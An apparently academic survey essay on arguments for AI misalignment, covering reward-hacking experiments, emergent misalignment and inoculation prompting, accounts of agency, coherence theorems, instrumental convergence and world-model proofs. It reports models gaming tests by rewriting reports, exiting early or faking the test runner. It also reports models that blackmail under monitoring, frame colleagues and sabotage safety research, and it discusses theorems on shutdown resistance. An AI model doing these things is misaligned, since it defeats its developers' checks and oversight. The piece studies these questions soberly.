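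Defenders of the argument can reply that it needs only a gap, at any point in the process, between what the process selects for and the goals its products have. They can also find such a gap in Pope's preferred comparison, human learning within a lifetime. In Turner's example, someone who eats pizza with friends comes to care about pizza and friends, which isn't the same as caring about the brain's reward signal. But pizza and friends did accompany the reward, so someone who expects AI systems to learn this way should expect unintended goals that are fairly close to what developers rewarded, and has less reason to expect completely alien ones.

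One objection to the third premise comes from selective breeding. Natural selection has had only a few generations to respond to effective contraception, whereas a developer who noticed something similar in a model could retrain it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that if careful people bred animals for both intelligence and friendliness, and kept checking the results, the friendliness might last until the animals were far beyond human ability. Boudry and Friederich's example of dogs supports the first part of this suggestion. But breeders can select only for behaviour they see, and an animal that is friendly in a kennel may act differently once it can do things that were impossible there. Christiano also expects the method to fail eventually, so much of the disagreement is about how capable the animals would be by then.

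The word "will" in the conclusion is still too strong. One counterexample refutes the claim that selecting for a result always produces systems with that result as their goal, and Turner needed evolution only for this. It can't show that AI training will fail in the same way, just as one affectionate dog can't show that it will succeed. This case depends on the second of the four tests, whether a mechanism explains the property. Evolution and AI training both act on behaviour, so neither can distinguish between two goals that have produced the same behaviour so far. This explains how an unintended goal can survive training. To find out how often that will happen, and which goal will survive, researchers have to study training itself.

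### Same hack, different description

In November 2025 Anthropic published experiments that did so. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks from the company's production training, in which a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. Claude rarely found these loopholes unaided, so the researchers told the models about them, either in the prompt or through invented documents like those Højmark and colleagues used. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 reproduction by Golechha, Black and Bloom for the UK's AI Security Institute, lists three of the tricks. A model could create an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program before the tests run, or rewrite the test report to read "passed".

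After learning to hack, Anthropic's models also misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding tests. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. This spread from a narrow bad habit to wider misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that presented hacking as acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. The models still hacked, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

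In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same pattern in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, along with hints about how to cheat. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from an automated auditor that tested the model in varied scenarios. The other two were how often the model turned to blackmail or similar misconduct when a new monitoring system threatened to expose it, and how often it framed a colleague for breaking financial rules.

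| Training | Learned to hack? | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking with no reassurance | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs |
| Hacking with "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" in the prompt | Yes | Close to that of models that never hacked |
| Documents approving of hacking first, then hacking with no reassurance | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs |

The models in the first two rows were trained on the same tasks and rewarded for the same cheating, but they generalized differently. So what else a model learned depended on how the cheating was described, as well as on the reward and the behaviour itself. Studying evolution could not have revealed this, because organisms don't read explanations of their genes while selection acts on them.

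The third row is more surprising. Jose and Stastny had trained the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. Before the reinforcement learning, the model spoke well of hacking and defended this view when challenged. Afterwards, each of the four runs scored worse than every one of the five runs without the documents, which would happen by chance about one time in 126. Evidently, a belief the model could state and defend didn't have the same effect as a sentence in the prompt.

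Documents could still influence what a model learned later. In another experiment, a model trained on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After it then learned to hack, it gave that kind of moral reasoning much more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model, so this is still a hypothesis.

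### How far the result extends

Inoculation may also hide some misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate bad examples, such as insecure code, with a prompt that made the behaviour acceptable. The models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculating one, even if its meaning was the opposite. They still misbehaved, but less often, when the examples came from the model being trained or included written reasoning.

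Mixing good examples with bad ones had a similar effect. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When prompted to format its answers as a piece of Python text, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time, so a developer who ran only the standard questions would have missed nearly all of the misalignment.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that whether a model cheats can depend on the prompt. Two small Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training prompt and almost never after the researchers removed one sentence from it. This suggests that a model can learn a response to a particular sentence rather than a general view about cheating. It would also explain why a well-behaved model can change when someone puts the sentence back.

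Other groups had trouble reproducing the spread of misbehaviour. The models that Golechha and colleagues trained learned to hack consistently, but the wider effects varied a great deal. One small model framed its colleague in 65% of trials but acted against the monitoring system in only 4%. A prompt that asked models to hack led to the highest average misalignment, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. A reader commenting on their post asked how much weight to give this, and the reply was that the results were too noisy to draw much from.

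In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov let two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, discover the loopholes for themselves. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and sometimes replaced the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models came to cheat often, and they also cheated on some new tasks. Yet they showed essentially no wider misalignment, even when the researchers told them during training that hacking was terrible and evil. This suggests that disobeying a moral instruction is not enough to give a model a bad character.

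Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them to imitate insecure code, so they weren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov think the varied loopholes may have taught the models a set of separate tricks. They also suggest that documents about reward hacking, which Anthropic used and they did not, lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait and associate it with a malicious character. Researchers could test this second idea by giving the same two models such documents before repeating the training.

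## What counts as an agent

Asking whether a trained model seeks reward assumes that it is the sort of thing that can seek anything. Philosophers usually define an agent as something that can act intentionally, and they explain intentional action by the agent's mental states. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes, some beings seem to be agents even though they can't act intentionally. Researchers who study machines have looked for definitions that don't depend on whether a machine has a mind. The main ones lead to different answers about whether a thermostat, an ant colony or a language model with tools is an agent.

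### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that something is an agent if treating it as one is a good way to predict it. We assume that it has certain beliefs and desires, work out what it would be rational for it to do, and expect it to do that. He called this the intentional stance. It works poorly for a falling stone, because we can't work out from "it wants to reach the ground" that the stone will follow a parabola, as we can from Newton's laws. Dennett thought the thermostat was the simplest artefact for which the approach works at all.

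Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. Described as a device, a system follows rules that link inputs to outputs. Described as an agent, it has a goal and usually takes the best available step towards it. Each description gives some probability to the behaviour that someone actually observed. If D is that probability for the device description and A for the agent description, and we start with no preference between them, then

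P(agent) = A / (A + D).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, each move depended on the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle. The agent description assumed that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. They were still nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the odds strongly favoured a device.

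The thermostat is a borderline case, because its mechanical description, "start heating if the room is too cold", is about as simple as its goal, "keep the room near the chosen temperature". A network that plays Go without searching ahead is clearly an agent, because its mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. A language model that repairs software is also an agent, since its task is far shorter to state than its parameters.

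### When actions have different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would behave the same way if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

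In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Suppose someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Going right then succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn about the new ice will go left. An experimenter who makes many such changes can work out which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

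A thermostat fails this test because, if an engineer replaces the heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on as the room gets colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts if actions start to have different effects, but the finished network generally doesn't, because its parameters no longer change.

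A language model with tools is a less obvious case, since it can adapt while its parameters stay fixed. If it reads that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it can choose another command. To the extent that it does this reliably, it counts as an agent even when considered separately from its training process.

An ant colony adapts too. Ants that find food lay a scent trail on the way home, and when the food runs out they stop renewing it, so the trail fades and fewer ants follow it. It is harder to say whether the colony is one agent or thousands. Kenton and colleagues' method can't separate agents that share a goal. When they applied it to a model of a human and a robot who wanted the same thing, it wrongly assigned every decision to a single agent. An ant colony may be a single agent, but the method can't settle the question, because it would identify only one agent even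 if each ant were a separate one.

### Agents that maintain themselves

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set a much stricter standard. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's body but follow no norm, so they aren't actions. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but the mother is acting, not the kitten. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs its own membrane, powers its own movement, and will die without food, so finding food counts as success for the bacterium whatever an observer thinks.

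An ant colony probably counts as an agent, since it raises its own workers and dies out if foraging fails. A thermostat doesn't, because people built it and chose its target. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude that language models don't count either, because people keep them running and training scores them by an external standard. Memory and tools make a model more of a source of its own activity, but it still doesn't maintain itself or set its own norms. They also say that a model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. That claim is out of date, because coding agents now routinely run tests and correct what fails, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

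The table applies the four accounts to all three cases. Some verdicts are the authors' own, and the others follow from their definitions.

| Account | Thermostat | Ant colony | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| We predict it well by ascribing beliefs and desires | Barely | Yes, when it forages | Yes |
| An agent description explains its behaviour better than a device description | Nearly a tie | Probably | Probably |
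| It would act differently if its actions had different effects | No, unless we include its designers | Yes | Yes, if it can read about the change |
| It maintains itself and acts on its own norms | No | Probably | No |

### Reference frames

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no account can avoid such disagreements. They start from the strictest of the four accounts and divide it into four conditions. They argue that to tell whether a system meets any of these conditions, we first have to make a choice that facts about the system don't determine. They call the full set of these choices a reference frame.

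- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action.** Whether a system originates its actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.
- **Goal.** We can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C. Any behaviour at all is rational for a system that values nothing, since no action is then worse than another.
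- **Adaptation.** A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, so it adapts. But it always gives the same output at the same temperature, so we can also call it a fixed rule that never adapts.

One result in *Agents and Devices* shows how much such choices can matter. The triangle seemed to head for the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. For these same moves, the odds are about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent if the agent description allows for changes of goal, and about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device if it doesn't.

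### Relative or arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but velocity also depends on a frame, and physicists don't consider it arbitrary. A passenger walking forward at 1 metre per second in a train that moves at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Once we choose a frame, there is one right answer. The rule v′ = v − u converts a velocity v into the frame of an observer moving at velocity u. Observers in every frame also agree on some facts, such as whether two trains collide.

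Agency has the first of these features, because a thermostat either qualifies as an agent or doesn't once we have fixed all four choices. It also seems to have the last, because people who define an agent differently can still agree that the thermostat will keep switching on the cooler as the room gets colder.

Agency lacks a general rule for converting between frames. Kenton and colleagues come closest to one, in an example from reinforcement learning. One part of a system, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model correctly treats these as two agents with different goals, and a coarser model correctly treats them as a single agent that seeks reward. A third model, which treats only the critic as an agent, is wrong, and it falsely implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Experiments on the actor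 would expose the mistake. So a frame can be wrong, and two correct frames can describe the same system at different levels of detail. But Kenton and colleagues leave the general method for moving between levels to later work, and Abel and colleagues offer neither a formal definition of a frame nor a principle for choosing one.

The comparison with velocity also fits some of the four choices better than others. It fits the choice of boundary well, because a boundary specifies which system we are asking about. The thermostat alone and the thermostat with its designers are different systems, so one can adapt and the other not, without contradiction. Deciding how much change counts as adaptation is more like deciding how high a hill must be to count as a mountain. People can disagree about the word "mountain" and still agree on the height of every hill.

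Goals are different again, because a disagreement about them can be more than a choice of frame. The robot described earlier learned to reach a target that was the only red object in every training room. One observer says that it seeks the target, and another says that it seeks red things. They expect different behaviour in a room where the target is blue, so an experiment could show that one of them is wrong.

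Barandiaran and colleagues would also deny that the boundary is always up to the observer. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on forever. They conclude that agents must mark themselves off, as the bacterium does by rebuilding its membrane. Someone still has to choose self-repair as the criterion, but biologists can then find out where the membrane is, whereas they can't discover a boundary in this way for Bohr's stick.

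I think agency is therefore relative but not arbitrary, as long as people state their frame and keep to it. Changing frames partway through an argument causes errors. For example, thermostat designers would respond if heaters became coolers, but this is no reason to expect the thermostat itself to respond. Similarly, training adapts a model to whatever earns reward, but this doesn't show that the trained model will adapt that way on its own.

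### Is agency a kind?

A category can be relative to a frame and still support predictions. Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, argues that agency is a real functional kind, in nature and in machines, and that its one essential property is the ability to model the outcomes of possible actions, including those the agent doesn't take. This property is meant to be "super-explanatory", which makes it similar to the core properties in Khalidi's account of natural kinds. For example, a system with this ability can act sensibly in a new situation and change its plan when it learns that an action has a new effect.

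A thermostat is not an agent by this definition. An ant colony adapts, but it may not be an agent either, because its trails strengthen and fade without anything in the colony comparing the routes beforehand. A language model with tools appears to qualify if it predicts what each of two edits to a program would do and uses those predictions to choose between them.

Some writers on AI safety deny that agency is a natural kind. They see it as a concept that helps people predict one another, and they think actual behaviour comes from a mix of impulses, emotions and rules of thumb. They worry that treating agency as something deeper encourages people to think that a true agent would consistently maximise something, and that humans and animals are imperfect versions of such an agent. They compare agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit thought that asking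 whether someone is still the same person is a way of asking about other facts, such as how far their memories and character have continued.

Their critics reply that whether agency is a natural kind depends on what the term means. If a natural kind must have a sharp boundary, agency isn't one, but neither are many of the categories that biologists rely on. If it only has to be useful within a science, as on a view like Quine's, agency may well qualify. The critics add that doubts about perfect maximisers are doubts about a theory of rationality, and many definitions of agency don't mention maximising.

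Both sides could accept that agency is useful for some predictions. Saying which ones is harder, and deciding whether agency is a kind doesn't help much with that.

### Planning without persistence

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a profile. A system can have more or less goal-directedness, autonomy, direct influence on its surroundings, long-term planning, and ability to act for reasons. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) uses a similar list of seven capacities, including learning from feedback. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of them. A sponge larva has a few, since it can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle, but it can't plan. Chai and Railton nevertheless call the seven a functional kind, because the capacities support one another. For instance, feedback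 improves a system's expectations, and better expectations improve its decisions.

Agency could therefore be both a kind and a set of dimensions if the dimensions usually occur together, though they don't always. A satellite navigation system plans a route across a continent but accepts a new destination at once. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives such systems as examples of somewhat goal-directed systems with no drive to preserve themselves. A thermostat can keep the same target for decades without planning anything.

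These examples show that planning doesn't guarantee persistence, which is a system's tendency to hold on to its goals when someone tries to change them. Planning can still be evidence of persistence, because separate properties can be correlated, as height and weight are. Suppose that 50 of 100 systems plan well and 20 of the 100 are persistent. If the two properties are independent, about 10 of the 50 planners will be persistent. That is 20%, the same as for all the systems, so learning that a system plans is no evidence about its persistence. If instead 16 of the 20 persistent systems are planners, 32% of planners are persistent, and planning is some evidence of persistence.

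We can't use animals to estimate the strength of this correlation. An animal that stopped caring about food would starve, so natural selection preserved some goals in every species that plans. Nothing comparable happens to a navigation system that drops a destination.

If we define an agent as a system that plans and holds on to its goals, we have to establish that a language model holds on to its goals before we can call it an agent. That fails the first of the four tests, whether we can settle membership without assuming the conclusion. If "agent" means only a system that plans, we can show that a language model is an agent, but it doesn't follow that the model will hold on to its goals. Similarly, Barandiaran and colleagues' definition requires an agent to help sustain itself. If a language model counts as an agent only because it adapts when the effects of its actions change, we can't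 use their definition to predict that it will resist being switched off.

### Measurements of language models

Researchers have recently begun to measure some of these dimensions separately. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's abilities from its tendency to use them. If tests of each separate skill imply that a model could finish 80 jobs out of 100, but it finishes only 60 when it has to combine those skills, the shortfall counts against its goal-directedness. The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most of the models were not fully goal-directed.

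This is evidence that a model can have an ability without using it, although combining skills may itself be a skill that the model lacks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a related problem, that an agent that keeps failing may be pursuing its goal but unable to reach it. The researchers first tested one agent's basic capabilities and then changed its surroundings in controlled ways. Changes that left the task equally difficult made little difference, and the agent coped with instrumental goals, which it had to reach on the way to its final goal. But it did well less consistently on harder tasks, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals influenced its behaviour.

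So at least one system could handle the steps towards a goal and still be open to distraction from it. We can't infer from one agent how closely the two abilities are related in general. To find out, someone would have to measure planning and persistence separately in many models and see whether they increase together.

Capability and persistence toward a goal may become more closely linked as developers train models on longer tasks, because a model that loses track of its goal halfway through will rarely earn the reward. But this training would select for persistence in the face of distractions. A model that ignores every distraction for a week might still drop the task as soon as its user asks, so researchers would need to test separately for resistance to correction.

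## Theorems about all agents

Some theorems seem to make such testing unnecessary because they cover every agent that meets a definition, whatever it is made of. Applying them to an AI does not require comparing it with an animal or a company. They can apply even to a machine unlike anything that exists, provided that it meets their assumptions.

### Money pumps

The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each.

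- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

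The proof doesn't show that anything real satisfies the axioms. People often don't, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that expected utility theory wrongly predicts many of their decisions. But writers on AI risk have argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would satisfy the axioms, because an agent that doesn't can give up things it values and get nothing in return. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* defends this view and adds that if a superhuman machine still acted incoherently in some way, people would be unlikely to notice, so they might as well treat it as coherent.

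The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose someone will pay £1 to swap tea for coffee, £1 to swap coffee for cocoa, and £1 to swap cocoa for tea. After three trades they have the tea they started with and are £3 poorer.

Thornley (2023) argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem extends this result to all four axioms. The main problem is completeness. An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it choose the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

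Such an agent can still lose out. Suppose it can take the egg and a dollar now, or move on to a second choice between the album and the egg alone. It doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, so it may move on. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so it may then take the egg and end up with a dollar less than it could have had.

Thornley answers that the agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. If it has passed up the egg with the dollar, it would take the album. If the agent knows which offers are coming, can predict its own later choices and has transitive strict preferences, the policy protects it from every pump of this kind and never makes it act against a preference. So an agent can avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility. Other theorems that people cite don't show that it must maximize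 expected utility either. The complete class theorem, for example, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

One commenter replied with a theorem that does rule out circular preferences like the one with tea, coffee and cocoa. Thornley accepted it but pointed out that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. The commenter agreed that no coherence theorem exists in Thornley's sense, but found that sense odd because an English summary of a theorem rarely lists every assumption. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and proves it false in general.

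The two also agreed that we can't infer from coherence that an AI will pursue goals. A robot that only twitches satisfies all four axioms if we give a utility of 1 to every history in which it twitches and 0 to the rest. Even the person with the tea hasn't lost anything if they enjoyed the trading. The axioms restrict behaviour only once we've decided which outcomes the agent cares about, and an argument that AI will be dangerously goal-directed can't just assume what the AI cares about.

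### The off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A machine built only to make paperclips would make fewer if someone switched it off, changed its goal or took away its steel, so it has a reason to prevent all three. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence.

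*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the claim using Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. In a simplified version of one of its examples, a robot at a junction can switch itself off for good, enter a left-hand room with one place to stop, or enter a right-hand room with two. Its reward depends only on where it ends up.

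If the four end states have four different values, there are 24 ways to assign the values to the states. Switching off is best in 6 of them, the left room in 6 and the right room in 12. So staying on is best in three-quarters of the assignments, whatever the four values are.

The general theorem works the same way. Suppose an agent has two options, and the long-run possibilities that follow the first include a copy of those that follow the second. Suppose also that the agent can't reach either set of possibilities another way. Then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first option as favour the second. An agent that can shut down usually has many other possible long-run outcomes, so most rearrangements make it optimal to stay on.

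Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many goals. If each end state's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of n values averages n/(n + 1). The robot's power is therefore 1/2 when it is off and 2/3 in the right-hand room.

This definition of power doesn't imply that agents seek it, and sometimes they shouldn't. In one of the paper's examples, one road leads to a place with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three end states. Another road goes directly to a place with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of the three. The first road gives more power but is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the others.

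The theorem assumes that agents see the exact state they are in and always choose optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They also say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality assumption and shows that a wide range of decision procedures have the same tendency, as long as changing some parameter can redirect them from one outcome to another.

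### Counting states and counting goals

The count of end states depends on how we describe the situation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, the robot's options look like this:

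| Option | Share of goals it suits best, with one off state | With nine dream states |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off, or enter Dreamland | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Left room | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Right room | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The robot should now usually retire to Dreamland, by the same reasoning that made it avoid its off switch, and the danger would be easy to fix. One could plausibly object that a sensible agent would value all nine dreams about equally, but this means giving up the original argument's assumption that every rearrangement of values matters equally.

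Thorstad's other example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. A decent person values helping most. Three-quarters of the rearrangements of that person's values favour a crime, and adding more crimes would raise the share, but nobody thinks this makes the person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. The theorem is about the number of possible goals, so getting a probability from it also requires evidence about which goals training tends to produce.

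In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and asks what follows. He randomly assigns a value to each complete way the world could go, including what the AI does. Each value has the same expected value, is as likely to be high as low, and is independent of the others.

How often gathering resources first is best depends heavily on whether goals can cover what happens along the way or only the final outcome. Suppose an agent can take a prize now, or spend a day earning money and then choose between that prize and another. If it cares only about prizes, earning the money first is at least as good for every possible goal. If it may also care how it spends the day, it has three histories to value: taking the prize now, earning money and then taking that prize, and earning money and then taking the other. When all three values come from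 the same distribution, earning the money first is best for only two-thirds of goals. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, where gathering resources first would only delay the delivery.

Gallow proves that in a single choice between two acts, an agent with random desires is as likely to favour one as the other, even if one of them is to seize resources. But he finds that such an agent leans towards acts with more predictable results, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that may lead to more choices later. The last of these biases is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow shows that it differs from a drive to survive. Suppose an agent can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and is offered the same choice again each time it survives. Playing leads to more possible futures, so an agent with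 random desires will probably play.

Gallow has said that critics should question how he spreads probability over desires, and has invited them to suggest a better way. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, keeps the idea of random goals but is more favorable to the claim that power is useful for most goals. He finds some truth in the claim, but it often predicts little, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, a large fortune and command of an army each allow things that the other doesn't. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since such power would include most of what the other options offer. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent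 to preserve its goals.

No developer draws a model's goals at random, and training could make resistance to shutdown either more or less common than these distributions suggest.

### Good regulators

Another family of theorems concerns what a successful agent must know. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. People have used the title to argue that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them, but the proof shows much less than that.

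In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning it minimizes their entropy. Suppose outcome X occurs 60% of the time and outcome Y 40%, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the regulator sometimes allows Y in a state where it could have produced X, always producing X in that state might change the split to 70% and 30%, which would lower the entropy to 0.88 bits. So the best regulator never varies its response to a given state in a way that changes the outcome. It might still vary its response when the outcome stays the same, but the simplest such regulator doesn't.

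They therefore proved that the simplest of the best regulators gives one fixed response to each state of the system, and it is a "model" only in this sense. A roof keeps the floor dry by doing the same thing in all weather, which counts as a fixed response to each state, although a roof contains no information about the weather. The regulator also reacts to the state directly, so it does not need to predict or remember anything. It does not have to be good in the ordinary sense either. A heater that holds a room at exactly 50°C counts as one of the best regulators because its results are perfectly predictable.

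John Wentworth later proved a version closer to the slogan. His regulator must store its observations before it learns which of many goals it has to meet, so it must keep whatever information any of those goals might require. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt similarly proved that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their proof assumed that the agent's decisions don't affect the part of the environment it has to model.

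### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. This answers an old question in AI, whether an intelligent machine needs an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model and the machine can simply react to what it senses.

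Their proof is a method for extracting the predictions by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how likely a button is to open a door, and the true probability is 0.7. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

1. Pull the left lever, then press the button 100 times and have the door open at most k times.
2. Pull the right lever, then press the button 100 times and have the door open more than k times.

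The agent can't change how often the door opens, so a competent agent will pull the lever for the more likely result. The right lever wins 55% of the time when k is 69, and the left lever wins 54% of the time when k is 70. An experimenter who sees the agent switch levers at 70 can infer that the probability of the door opening is about 0.7 without looking inside the agent.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. An agent with a δ of 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent would. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, the error in the estimate of a probability p is at most

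√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When p is 0.7 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one with a δ of 0.5. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate, since raising n to 10,001 cuts the second figure to 0.009. But if p is one in a thousand and n is 101, even a perfect agent's error can be as large as 0.0045, more than four times p. An agent can therefore be very capable without knowing much about rare accidents. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that care only about the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract a model from such an agent's choices.

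The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and doesn't choose its actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions and requires the agent to be competent at far fewer goals. If the agent does choose at random, though, δ must be below one half.

Both papers assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out death, breakage and permanent shutdown. Turner and colleagues' argument about the off switch depends on a state that the agent can never leave, so their argument and the results of these papers can't apply to the same agent in the same environment. Someone who argues that a general AI must have a world model, and must therefore see that it should resist shutdown, is combining theorems with incompatible assumptions. Someone might find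 a proof that covers both cases, but neither paper provides one.

The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a world model in the sense that someone else could reconstruct the environment's probabilities from its choices. It doesn't show that the agent has an internal simulator or plans with one. A vast table of good responses filled in by training would also meet the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators, and that we can view even a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing one.

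Richens and colleagues tested their method on a trained agent. The average error in the extracted model fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, even though the agent strongly violated the theorem's competence assumption. This is encouraging for using the method on real systems, but the researchers knew the true probabilities of the test environment. Nobody has shown that a language model with tools meets the competence assumption in an office or on the open internet, where the states are hard to list.

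### Do language models have coherent preferences?

The axioms of expected utility are easier to test on current systems. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. It concluded that the models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data, and that coherence increases with scale. It also checked whether the utility of a lottery matched the average utility of its outcomes, as the theory requires.

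This is some evidence that larger models come closer to satisfying the axioms, at least when they answer questions. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in the same year that the preferences leading models express can change greatly with the question's format. A utility function fitted to one format may therefore not predict a model's answers in another, and it is even less likely to predict what the model will do as an agent.

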